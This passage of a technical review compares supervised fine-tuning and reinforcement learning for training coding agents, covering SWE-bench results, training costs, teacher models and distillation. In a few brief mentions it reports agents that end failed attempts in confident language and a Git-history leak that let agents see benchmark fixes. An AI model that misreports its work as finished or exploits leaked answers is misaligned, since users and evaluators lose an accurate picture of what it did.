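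*SWE-Fuse* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3 models in the same two stages. In some of its 14,350 SFT trajectories, the agent saw a few of the tests instead of the issue text and had to find the bug by debugging. With the total fixed at 4,000 trajectories, replacing up to half of the ordinary ones with trajectories of this kind changed the score by one task in 200.

After SFT and RL, the SWE-Fuse agents score 43.0% on the benchmark with 8 billion parameters and 60.2% with 32 billion. After SFT alone, the 8-billion-parameter agent solved 39.0% of a 200-task sample of the benchmark. The 4-point difference is an uncertain estimate of RL's contribution, because the choice of 200 tasks can by itself shift a score by two or three points.

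When RL started from an SFT model, the average reward rose over 60 steps from about 0.21 to 0.27 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from about 0.47 to 0.62 for the 32-billion-parameter one. In a run without SFT, it rose from about 0.13 to 0.28 in just over 200 steps. Wen and colleagues conclude that SFT both speeds up RL and raises the level it can reach. However, the run without SFT used the 32-billion-parameter model according to their text, but the 8-billion-parameter model according to the plot label. If the text is right, the run without SFT ended with less than half the reward of the run with it. If the label is right, RL alone reached about the same reward as SFT followed by RL, but took more steps.

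### Several attempts and a selector

Song and colleagues also ran each 32-billion-parameter agent eight times on every task. A separate model, SWE-World, read each patch together with the changed files and the tests, wrote a simulated test report and predicted whether the patch would pass. It did this three times per patch, and the patch with the highest average prediction became the agent's answer. The SFT agent's score rose to 70.2% and the RL agent's to 70.8%. The gap shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6 points (three tasks).

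If SWE-World reads the benchmark's hidden tests, it has information that a user would lack, so both scores are higher than a user could expect in practice. The comparison between the two agents is still fair because both had the same selector.

The gap would shrink with more attempts if RL mainly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Suppose the SFT agent solves a task in one attempt out of four and the RL agent in one out of two. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 90% for the SFT agent and 99.6% for the RL agent, so the difference falls from 25 percentage points to about 10.

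An imperfect selector could also hide a real difference between the agents, and SWE-World recognises only 71.4% of correct patches. The RL agent's pass@8 is 76.2%, so perfect selection would add 5.4 points to its score. The SFT agent's pass@8 is at least 70.2%, because a selector can't choose a correct patch that the agent never wrote. The RL agent's lead in pass@8 is therefore at most 6 points.

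Repeated attempts also close a much larger gap between two agents from different papers, both built on Qwen3-32B. DeepSWE-Preview, trained by RL, scores 42.2% with one attempt and 59.0% with sixteen. SWE-Lego, trained by SFT, scores 52.6% with one and 58.8% with sixteen. The two teams used different selectors, so the near-tie may be a coincidence, but the results show that a ranking can depend heavily on the number of attempts. A developer who can run many rollouts per task has less to gain from RL than one who needs a good patch on the first attempt.

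### Rejection fine-tuning and RL on a 72B model

Golubev and colleagues did not use a teacher model. Their base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, failed mostly because it wrote badly formatted commands, so they began with one round of rejection fine-tuning on its own successful trajectories. They then ran RL in two stages, the first with a 65K-token context. The second stage doubled the turn limit, extended the context to 131K tokens and dropped tasks that the agent solved too often or never.

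| Training so far | Verified, one attempt | Verified, ten attempts | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% ± 0.2 | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% ± 0.4 | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First RL stage | 35.7% ± 0.3 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second RL stage | 39.0% ± 0.5 | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The single-attempt scores are averages of ten runs, with standard errors. The ten-attempt column gives pass@10. The last two columns give single-attempt scores on recent tasks that Golubev and colleagues kept out of training.

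The first RL stage added 15.2 points, far more than noise, with the same model, scaffold and context length as rejection fine-tuning. This is good evidence that RL can improve a model well beyond a single round of fine-tuning on its own successes, but it does not show which part of RL is responsible. Unlike the fine-tuning stage, RL keeps collecting rollouts from the improved model and also learns from failures. Several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, each with new rollouts, would have separated the two effects.

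The evidence for the second stage is less convincing. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.3 points, but Golubev and colleagues tested the final agent with a longer context than the earlier agents. The score fell by 1.5 points on one set of recent tasks and rose by 0.5 points on the other. Each set has only about 40 tasks, so a small gain could have gone undetected.

### A 4B agent trained by RL alone

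*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL without any fine-tuning on trajectories, using about 1,500 synthetic tasks in five rounds of about 300. Over the five rounds, the model's resolve rate rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and finally 61.5%, each an average of three runs. A second evaluation of the same checkpoints gave 48.2%, 53.4%, 58.3%, 58.6% and 61.6%. The gain from a single round is therefore uncertain (the fourth added 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.3 in the second), although the total gain is clearly about 22 points.

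The tasks changed as the agent improved. For each task, a language model wrote an issue, a reference patch and hidden tests for a snapshot of a real repository. The current agent then attempted the task several times, and the pipeline revised it until about half of the attempts passed. This kept most tasks at a difficulty where the agent could learn from RL.

In one example, a task from the data-processing library optbinning concerned the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The agent was given three versions of the issue, with the same code, reference patch and tests. It never solved the version that left open whether the endpoints counted. When the issue defined the interval precisely but did not say where the fault was, the agent succeeded in half of its attempts. It always solved the version that named the class, the failing input and the error message.

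By the fifth round this procedure was yielding less. Kim, Shi and colleagues discarded their first attempt at that round, switched to a stronger model for writing tasks, and accepted only tasks that the agent solved at most half of the time. As a control for the first round, they also trained on about 300 real SWE-rebench tasks of suitable difficulty. This gave 48.0%, compared with 49.1% for the synthetic tasks, so synthetic tasks can apparently replace real ones here. Both sets were matched in difficulty to the agent, so the control does not test whether such matching helps.

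FrogNano's final score is high for a model of its size, and RL is only part of the reason. Its untrained base model, Qwen3.5-4B, already scored 39.4%, higher than SWE-Master's 4-billion-parameter agent after both SFT and RL, although that agent ran in a different scaffold. The scaffold strongly affects this model's score. In R2E-Gym, the untrained model solved only 8.3% of tasks, and about 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit. Kim, Shi and colleagues therefore wrote Leaf, a simpler scaffold with five tools, in which a reply without a tool call ends the attempt. In Leaf, the untrained model's score rose to 37.2%. The much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% in both scaffolds.

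Some of what the agent learned also depends on Leaf, the scaffold used for training. RL raised the score by 22.1 points in Leaf, but by 12.6 points (from 43.8% to 56.4%) in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The benchmark scores may be slightly inflated, because Kim, Shi and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to decide when to end a round and which checkpoint to continue from.

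Their agent never trained on a stronger model's actions, reasoning or patches, so in that sense it had no teacher. Stronger models could still help train it by writing the tasks and tests.

RL has now added very different amounts in five experiments. The table includes Raoof and colleagues' result with short programming exercises, described earlier.

| Agent before RL | Before | After | Gain in points |
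|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master 32B, after SFT | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 |
| SWE-Master 4B, after SFT | 27.6% | 33.4% | 5.8 |
| Raoof and colleagues, 8B, after SFT | 23.7% | 35.7% | 12.0 |
| Golubev and colleagues, 72B, after rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 39.0% | 18.5 |
| FrogNano 4B, no fine-tuning | 39.4% | 61.5% | 22.1 |

RL added less to the three agents that had already learned from a teacher. SWE-Master's smaller agent gained much less than FrogNano despite starting 12 points lower, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the difference. Agents may already learn from teacher trajectories much of what they would otherwise have to learn through RL, such as reproducing the bug and finishing within the limits. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Raoof and colleagues' result is the best from eight sources of RL tasks, measured on 100 benchmark tasks. The amount of RL also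 varied. FrogNano was trained for 1,000 updates with 256 rollouts each, while SWE-Master used 128 rollouts per update.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

These gains could come from solving tasks the model previously could not solve, or from solving the same tasks more consistently. Yue and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). In mathematics, short programming problems and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. On this view, RL concentrates a model's output on solutions it could already produce, and the model loses the ability to produce a few others.

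In response, *ProRL* (2025) reported that models trained with much longer RL runs than usual solved problems that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead objected to pass@k, which counts a success even when a base model with hundreds of attempts reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. This objection probably applies less to coding agents, because a wrong patch seldom passes a whole test suite by luck.

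In the two studies without a teacher, the RL agent's lead over its base model holds steady as the number of attempts grows. If RL only made agents more consistent, that lead should shrink. Golubev and colleagues' final agent leads its base model by 27.6 percentage points with one attempt and by 27.4 with ten. It solves more tasks in one attempt (39.0%) than the base model does in ten (31.0%). Kim, Shi and colleagues found that FrogNano's lead over its base model stays about the same up to eight attempts.

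Neither result refutes Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed far more than ten attempts to match the RL-trained models. The base models in these two comparisons may also have failed some tasks for trivial reasons. Qwen2.5-72B often failed to write valid commands, and in mini-SWE-agent the untrained Qwen3.5-4B ran out of turns on 31.6% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for FrogNano. RL that teaches an agent to format its commands and finish within the turn limit will raise pass@10 even if the agent understands code no better than before.

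Comparing RL with rejection fine-tuning removes some of this effect, because the fine-tuned model has already practised valid commands. Golubev and colleagues' final agent leads the fine-tuned model by 18.5 points with one attempt and 15.4 with ten, so most of the advantage remains. Their table also includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model they did not train. It has the same pass@10 as their final agent, 58.4%, but is much less consistent, solving only 22.8% of tasks in one attempt.

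RL may mostly improve consistency when an agent has already learned from a strong teacher. SWE-Master's results with eight attempts fit that explanation, but the difference in pass@8 could be as large as 6 points, so RL may also have produced some new solutions.

### Scores from different papers

The best-known agents of about 32 billion parameters come from different teams, with different data and evaluation settings.

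| Agent | Base model | Training | Scaffold | Protection against the Git leak | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | RL | R2E-Gym | Published before the leak was reported | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-32B | SFT | OpenHands | Later commits removed | 52.6% |
| SWE-Fuse | Qwen3-32B | SFT, then RL | Mini-SWE-agent-plus | Manual check of sample trajectories | 60.2% |
| SWE-HERO | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SFT | OpenHands | Later commits removed | 62.2% |
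| SWE-Master | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SFT, then RL | R2E-Gym | `git log` and `git show` blocked | 61.4% |

Later papers list DeepSWE-Preview's scaffold as OpenHands, from which R2E-Gym is adapted.

SWE-Lego's lead of 10.4 points over DeepSWE-Preview is too large to be noise, and the leak is unlikely to explain it. Any leaked fixes would have raised DeepSWE-Preview's score, and Tao and colleagues removed them before testing SWE-Lego. The true lead may be larger, since Bjarnason and colleagues measured only 34.4% for DeepSWE-Preview. Song and colleagues list SA-SWE-32B, another agent trained by RL from Qwen3-32B, at 39.4%, so DeepSWE-Preview's score is not unusually low for that approach.

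These scores do not show that SFT is the better training method, because SWE-Lego learned from a 480-billion-parameter model and DeepSWE-Preview had no teacher. The difference between them reflects the presence of a strong teacher as much as the training method. The training tasks also differed, since DeepSWE used R2E-Gym's, which Song and colleagues found relatively easy. FrogNano reached 61.5% using RL without a teacher, so scores near 40% are not a general limit of that approach, although FrogNano's base model is newer.

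SWE-HERO and SWE-Master are a closer match, and their scores differ by only 0.8 points, or four tasks. SWE-HERO's score is an average of three evaluations with up to 100 turns per task, while SWE-Master allows 150 turns. SWE-HERO reached its score by imitation alone, so RL is not necessary for results at this level from this base model. But it trained on more than 300,000 trajectories, compared with about 12,600 in SWE-Master's SFT stage. The additional imitation data may have made up for the missing RL stage, or the different teachers may explain the result. RL might also have improved SWE-HERO further.

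SWE-Fuse and FrogBoss-32B both combine SFT and RL and start from the same base model as SWE-Lego. SWE-Fuse scores 60.2%, 7.6 points above SWE-Lego, but its trajectories and scaffold also differ and its protection against the leak was weaker, so the gap may not be due to RL alone. FrogBoss-32B scores 54.6%, only 2.0 points above SWE-Lego. The apparent benefit of RL therefore depends heavily on which pipeline is compared, and the comparisons within SWE-Master are a better guide to its size.

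### How RL runs fail

RL can also leave an agent worse than it was before training. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that RL often becomes unstable or collapses when trajectories exceed dozens of steps. It also reports that the starting model is important, because generic pretrained models often misuse tools or repeat the same actions endlessly. *SWE-TRACE* emphasises that training is harder when the only reward comes at the end of a long trajectory.

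In about 5% of SWE-Master's early rollouts, the agent fixed the issue but never submitted its patch. Some agents kept checking a correct fix, and others wrote tests so strict that their own patch could not pass. An ordinary pass/fail reward would count these rollouts as failures, although they contained roughly one in eight of all correct patches. Training would then push the model away from sound work, the average reward would fall, and the run would eventually collapse.

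Giving such patches half the reward, as described earlier, prevents this. Suppose that, in a group of four attempts, one submits a correct patch, one has a correct patch but runs out of turns before submitting it, and two fail. Without the half reward, the unfinished attempt has an advantage of −1/3, the same as the failures. With it, the advantages are +5/6 for the submitted patch, +1/6 for the unfinished one and −1/2 for each failure. Training then reinforces the unfinished attempt, but less strongly than the submitted one.

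DeepSWE's developers had recommended giving unfinished rollouts no reward and leaving them out of the loss. When Song and colleagues tried this on SWE-Master, the reward fell steadily and training collapsed. They suggest that the method stabilised DeepSWE's training because DeepSWE started RL without SFT and used easier tasks. Kim, Shi and colleagues also give half the reward to correct but unfinished attempts and keep them in the loss.

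Other problems develop more slowly. FrogNano's reasoning grew longer from round to round, which made training slower and further improvement harder. From the third round on, Kim, Shi and colleagues reduced the reward for successful attempts that used many tokens. In the third round, the average output fell by 19% while the score continued to rise. The agent also lost useful habits, such as issuing several tool calls at once, which it did often after the second round but in only 1.7% of cases by the end.

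A model can also become too sure of its choices to explore alternatives. Researchers track this through the entropy of its outputs, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Entropy fell during RL in both SWE-Master and FrogNano but did not collapse. SWE-Fuse adjusts its clipping according to entropy. When the model was uncertain, this allows larger updates towards successful attempts and smaller updates away from failed ones.

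Faulty tests also cause problems, because RL relies on their results being correct. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. That filter and several others reduced their collection from 21,336 tasks to 7,249.

When a task is so hard that every rollout in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from that group. After a failed attempt, *FC-SWE* (2026) restarts the agent from the original repository, with the failed patch and the test output in the agent's context. If every first attempt fails but one of these retries passes, the group contains both outcomes and RL can learn from it.

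### Behaviour after RL

SFT reduced SWE-Master's average to about 94 turns per task, but RL then raised it to 111, with the most common length between 120 and 140 turns. After RL, the agent ran more commands and made more edits, which Song and colleagues interpret as more repeated testing and debugging. Not all of the extra turns are necessary. When the team fine-tuned the RL agent again, on teacher trajectories that used code-navigation tools, the average fell to 92 turns and the score hardly changed (61.0%).

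FrogNano's development was less regular. The average number of steps fell from 37.8 to 20.1 in the first round, then rose to 62.9 by the fifth. The share of attempts in which the agent checked its work rose from 53.4% for the base model to 94.3%. This habit seems useful, since among attempts at the same task, those that passed were 8.1 percentage points more likely to include a test after the last edit. They were also 7.0 points more likely to end with confident language, but 65.1% of failed attempts ended that way too, so the agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether its patch works.

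Kim, Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned FrogNano on successful attempts from its own earlier checkpoints. One version went back to making several tool calls at once and took about a third fewer steps, but its score fell by 1.9 points. Another version, meant to improve the score, raised it from 61.5% to 62.3%, which is within the noise. Together with SWE-Master's return to shorter attempts, these results suggest that SFT after RL can change how an agent works while preserving most of what it learned from RL.

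Diagnosis remained the main weakness of agents trained by imitation, even with more testing. Kim, Shi and colleagues attribute 90.8% of FrogNano's failures to faulty reasoning and only 7% to stopping too early. In about 70% of failures, the patch never fixed the issue, most often because the agent had misidentified the cause or misread the request. In one case it took "-1 hour 30 minutes" to mean −60 + 30 minutes instead of −90.

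## The teacher: cost, access and the limit it sets

A student agent is cheap to train partly because someone else has already paid to train its teacher. The most detailed cost comparison between SFT and RL omits that expense. The teacher's ability also affects how good the student can become, and the companies with the strongest models restrict who may train on their outputs.

### SERA's cost accounts

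Shen and colleagues put the cost of a competitive 32-billion-parameter agent at about $2,000. This covers both recording the trajectories and training the student, which together take 40 GPU-days on Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour. Their best agent, SERA-32B, probably cost more. In a series of runs with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, an agent that cost $1,382 scored 44.0% and one that cost $2,987 scored 46.6%. SERA-32B scored 49.5% after training on about 25,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6, which come to about $4,300 at 17 cents each.

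A trajectory costs 18.7 cents when the team runs GLM-4.5-Air on its own GPUs, with 13.1 cents spent on running the teacher and 5.6 cents on training the student. A SWE-smith trajectory from Claude 3.7 Sonnet costs 52.3 cents. The largest part of that pays for reprocessing earlier context, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Over an average of 35 calls, the teacher processes about 749,000 tokens of old context and generates only 7,700 new tokens.

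To compare SERA with agents that reached lower scores, Shen and colleagues fit a curve to their own runs:

$$y = c - a\,x^{-b}$$

Here y is the resolve rate in per cent, x is the cost in thousands of dollars, and c is the score that the curve approaches as spending grows, which they estimate at about 70. With c fixed at 70, their seven measured points give a ≈ 27.1 and b ≈ 0.116. The cost of reaching a given score y* is then

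$$x^* = \left(\frac{a}{c - y^*}\right)^{1/b}$$

SkyRL, a system for training agents by RL, produced the agent SA-SWE-32B from Qwen3-32B in 4,601 GPU-hours, which cost $9,202. The agent scored 39.4%. For that score, the formula gives (27.1/30.6)^8.6, or about 0.35, so SERA would need roughly $350 to match it.

| Agent | Score | Its cost | SERA's cost for the same score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
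| SA-SWE-32B (RL) | 39.4% | $9,202 | $352 | 26 |
| SWE-smith (SFT) | 32.6% | $3,395 | $60 | 57 |

The curve is nearly flat in this range, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in cost. Noise could easily move SA-SWE-32B's score by one point, which would change the ratio from 26 to about 20 if the score were higher or 35 if it were lower. The $60 in the second row is an extrapolation, because the cheapest run that Shen and colleagues measured cost $75 and scored 33.5%.

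Most of SERA's cost advantage over SWE-smith comes from the choice of teacher and base model. SERA costs 57 times less because each trajectory costs about a third as much and it needs about 320 of them, where SWE-smith used 6,402. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the teacher, Qwen3-32B reached only 30.0% with 4,776 SERA trajectories, less than it reached with 400 from GLM-4.5-Air. SWE-smith's 32.6% also comes from an older base model, Qwen 2.5-32B, while SERA's Qwen3-32B solves 24.4% of the tasks before any training.

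The comparison with SkyRL is fairer, since both agents start from Qwen3-32B, but the price per trajectory seems to cover only one teacher run. Each of SERA's second-run trajectories requires a first run, so a developer who trains on second runs alone pays for two. That would raise the price to about 32 cents and lower the cost ratio from 26 to about 15. The cost figures also leave out salaries, failed experiments and the containers that SERA reused from SWE-smith. RL budgets usually omit similar items, and RL may need more engineering because it must coordinate live environments with training.

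The cost estimates become unreliable at higher scores. Shen and colleagues predict in one appendix that matching Devstral-Small-2's 50.0% would cost $7,000 with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, used through a commercial interface, but in another appendix they give $23,000 for the same setup. Imitation was clearly much cheaper than these RL runs for scores around 40%, but it is unclear how much cheaper it would be at 50%.

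### Who pays for the teacher

None of these figures includes the cost of training GLM-4.5-Air. Critics can therefore argue that SFT only moves the cost of RL to whoever trained the teacher, since strong open-weight models have usually been trained with RL. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, describes a joint RL stage in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments.

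Training and evaluating Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, used 51,219,741 sandboxes, the isolated environments in which an agent runs commands, according to the company's technical report, cited by Xu Youyang (2026) in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. The sandboxes drew on about 1.5 million different system images. A sandbox could spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next command, so Moonshot built software to freeze idle ones and free their memory. The total cost is unknown. According to Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, Moonshot has not disclosed the number of GPUs, training tokens or GPU-hours behind the model's main pretraining.

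The reply is that the teacher's developer pays this cost once, and every student shares it. Suppose training a teacher costs T, and each further agent costs R by RL or S by imitation. Training N students by imitation is cheaper overall, even counting the teacher, when

$$N > \frac{T}{R - S}$$

If R is SkyRL's $9,202 and S is SERA's $352, the saving is $8,850 per student. A teacher with a hypothetical training cost of $10 million would pay for itself after about 1,130 students. In practice the threshold is lower, because developers train such models to sell or use them and would do so even if no students were trained from them. When a developer rents a commercial teacher, the price of each call also helps pay for the teacher's training.

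RL also relies on other people's spending. SA-SWE-32B began as Qwen3-32B, whose pretraining cost is in neither budget, and stronger models wrote FrogNano's training tasks. The teacher's past cost is irrelevant to a team deciding how to train one more agent, as long as the team is allowed to use the teacher, but it matters a great deal to the field because cheap imitation depends on someone continuing to train better teachers.

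### Students that fall short of their teachers

General-purpose students have so far scored below their teachers on SWE-bench Verified. If a student could never outperform its teacher, imitation would only copy existing ability to other models. In the table, SERA-32B-GA is the version of SERA-32B trained on GLM-4.5-Air's trajectories.

| Student | Teacher | Setting | Student's score | Teacher's score |
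|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-HERO-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Can run code | 62.2% | 69.6% |
| SWE-HERO-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Cannot run code | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.6 | 32K context | 49.5% | 60.8% |
| SERA-32B-GA | GLM-4.5-Air | 32K context | 46.6% | 50.5% |

SWE-HERO's two results suggest that the size of the gap between teacher and student depends on the training data. When neither model can run code, the student is only 1.7 points behind. Being able to run code raises the teacher's score by 10.2 points but the student's by only 4.5. The student trained mostly on trajectories without execution, so it had far less practice using test results. Training on more trajectories with execution might narrow the gap, although Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher partly limits how well the student can perform.

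That ceiling is not mathematically fixed at the teacher's average score. In the earlier reproduction-script example, filtering out the source's failures produced a student that succeeded more often than the source. A student may also solve some tasks only occasionally. SWE-HERO-32B solves 79.8% of the benchmark at least once in 32 attempts, more than its teacher solves in one. The teacher would presumably also do better with 32 attempts, but the figure shows how much the student could gain by becoming more consistent.

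SERA's fitted curve, which has a ceiling of about 70%, is poor evidence of how far students can surpass their teacher. It describes students of GLM-4.5-Air, which scores 50.5% in the same setting, so it implies that they will eventually beat their teacher by almost 20 points, but the largest run used to fit the curve scored 46.6%. Shen and colleagues expect any lead over a teacher to be modest, and advise switching to a stronger teacher once progress levels off.

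### Specialising in one repository

A student has a better chance of matching its teacher on a single codebase. With GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, Shen and colleagues trained separate specialists for Django, SymPy and Sphinx, each on 8,000 trajectories recorded in its own repository. They took snapshots of the code at five points between the earliest and latest benchmark tasks and ran their generation method on functions from each snapshot. They tested each specialist on the benchmark's tasks from its own repository.

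| Repository | Specialist, 32K | Teacher, 32K | Specialist, 64K | Teacher, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231 tasks) | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 51.2% ± 1.8 | 56.6% ± 0.7 | 58.6% ± 1.4 |
| SymPy (75 tasks) | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 48.0% ± 4.6 | 56.0% ± 1.3 |
| Sphinx (44 tasks) | 37.1% ± 7.0 | 43.5% ± 0.6 | 35.6% ± 1.3 | 48.9% ± 2.0 |

With a 32K context, the Django specialist scores 1.0 point higher than its teacher, a difference of about two tasks and less than one standard error. The SymPy specialist's lead of 2.2 points could also be noise. Both leads depend on the limit on patch size described earlier, which helped on these same test tasks. Without it, the Django specialist scored 49.9%. The specialists therefore match their teacher on two of the three repositories but do not clearly beat it on any.

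Specialisation did help the Django student, however. A student trained on 10,000 trajectories from many repositories scored 45.6% on the Django tasks, 6.6 points below the specialist, a gap of about six standard errors. On SymPy the general student scored 48.9%, the same as the teacher, so specialisation could add less. A student trained on 4,000 trajectories from each of the two repositories scored 50.1% on Django and 46.2% on SymPy. Its average of 48.2% is only 0.9 points above the general student's.

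Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the specialist having learned the repository's layout, helper functions and conventions during training, while the teacher has to find them again in every attempt. On the `parse_duration` issue, a specialist could open the right file without searching for it, which would leave more room in the context window for the fix.

This should matter most when the context window is small. The results fit that prediction, since the teacher leads on all three repositories, by 2.0 to 13.3 points, when the window is doubled to 64K tokens. Shen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the specialists trained on at most 32K tokens and never learned to use a longer window. Training specialists on longer trajectories would show which explanation matters more.

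The snapshots may also have given the specialists an advantage. None of the training tasks came from the benchmark, but a snapshot taken after a benchmark bug was fixed contains the corrected code. A specialist could have learned some of that code from the teacher's work on nearby functions. The three projects are also public, so the base model had probably been trained on their code. A company with private code would want help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so its specialist might gain less.

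### RL where the teachers run out

Shen and colleagues accept that synthetic trajectories may not be enough at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, and that RL may then be the only way to improve further. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provides supporting evidence from agents in simulated 3D environments. Students that imitated several teachers and also learned from their own rewards did better than students that only imitated, and their lead grew during training. The paper concludes that a student needs its own rewards to outperform its teacher.

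Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has provided newer evidence by doing further RL on open-weight models that had already undergone a great deal of it. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes RL starting from Kimi K2.7. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026), published two months later, describes RL on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
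|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | – | – | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | – | – | 21.5% | 27.3% |

SWE-1.7 gained 4.3 to 12.2 points over its starting model. Cognition reports gains of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks for SWE-2, and the four in the table range from 4.5 to 5.8. This version of FrontierCode has only 100 tasks, so its 5.8-point gain is uncertain on its own, but all seven comparisons favour the model with more RL. These results contradict the idea of a "post-training ceiling", at least for Kimi's models. Training a general model further on coding may have weakened it in other areas, which these benchmarks would not show.

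Pan, Baronio and colleagues attribute the progress of SWE-1.7 partly to keeping the model from concentrating its probability on too few tokens. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, samples the third, and then fails the task. RL lowers the third token's raw score and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the first token's score rises about four times as much as the second's. Over a long run, such updates push the probability of the alternatives towards zero. The team therefore used top-p sampling, which avoids most of these rare choices by drawing only from the most probable tokens.

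SWE-2's reward also includes the cost of the work:

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

S is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 otherwise, C is the rollout's cost, and λ_e sets the weight of cost at each effort level a user can choose. At medium effort, SWE-2 scores higher on FrontierCode than SWE-1.7 and averages 53 steps per task, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7. Imitation gives less direct control over cost, because the student also learns the length of its teacher's attempts.

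Stronger closed models existed when Cognition trained SWE-2. On Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%, about twice SWE-2's 27.3%. The experiments show that RL can improve on the best open models, but Cognition reports no version fine-tuned on a stronger model's trajectories, so they do not rule out further gains from imitation.

### Distillation and RL in open frontier models

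Developers of large open models now use both methods. SWE-Master imitates a teacher first and then gains a few more points from RL, but these developers often start with RL to train several specialists, then distil them into one model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then RL in its own domain. On-policy distillation has entirely replaced the mixed-domain RL stage that ended the previous version's pipeline.

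*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline. On mathematics and coding benchmarks, the combined student matched or exceeded the strongest specialist in most domains. A student that learns from several teachers can thus outperform individual ones, although here RL had already produced the abilities that the student combined.

Other developers vary the details. In *Motif 3* (2026), seven specialists grade the student's rollouts using only the probability of each token the student wrote, and this stage doesn't use test results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two specialists, one for agentic work and one for helpfulness and safety, and compares probabilities across all possible next tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports merging the weights of its RL-trained specialists directly, then repairing the merged model with targeted SFT. According to Cognition, Kimi K3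 was made by training a separate specialist for each combination of domain and effort level, then merging them by on-policy distillation. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights RL in the model's post-training.

Distillation lets these developers train and test each specialist separately before combining them. It does not save them the cost of RL, because they still pay to train the teachers with it. They also have full access to their teachers, including the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. A small team that wants to learn from another company's model often has much less access.

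### Access to other companies' models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their models' outputs. Several of the data sets described earlier, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, contain trajectories from these companies' models, so a business that plans to sell an agent trained on this data has to consider those terms.

Providers of closed models also often hide the models' full reasoning, and removing the reasoning from SERA's trajectories cancelled the benefit of training on them. This may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a much weaker teacher than GLM-4.5-Air, even though the two score about the same on the benchmark. With nearly equal numbers of trajectories, Claude's students scored 30.0% and GLM's scored 38.5%. Shen and colleagues suspect that GLM's longer and more elaborate reasoning explains part of the difference.

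Open-weight models largely avoid both problems. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that open weights permit fine-tuning, distillation and closer study, but the owner still sets the usage policy. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that offer the model as a service and earn more than $20 million in 12 months. Very large commercial products built on it must display its name.

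In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxy services to get around regional restrictions, broke the providers' terms, and used techniques to extract hidden reasoning. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method but describe these campaigns as the core of the companies' development strategy.

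The amount of data does not settle whether distillation was that important. A billion tokens is a tiny fraction of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens, but it is more than SERA-32B's entire training set, so billions of tokens could noticeably improve a model's coding. Moonshot also invested heavily in its own training environments, as Kimi K3's 51 million sandboxes show. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This is weak evidence, because the choice of training tasks could produce the same pattern.

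Some of the agencies' dates are also inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

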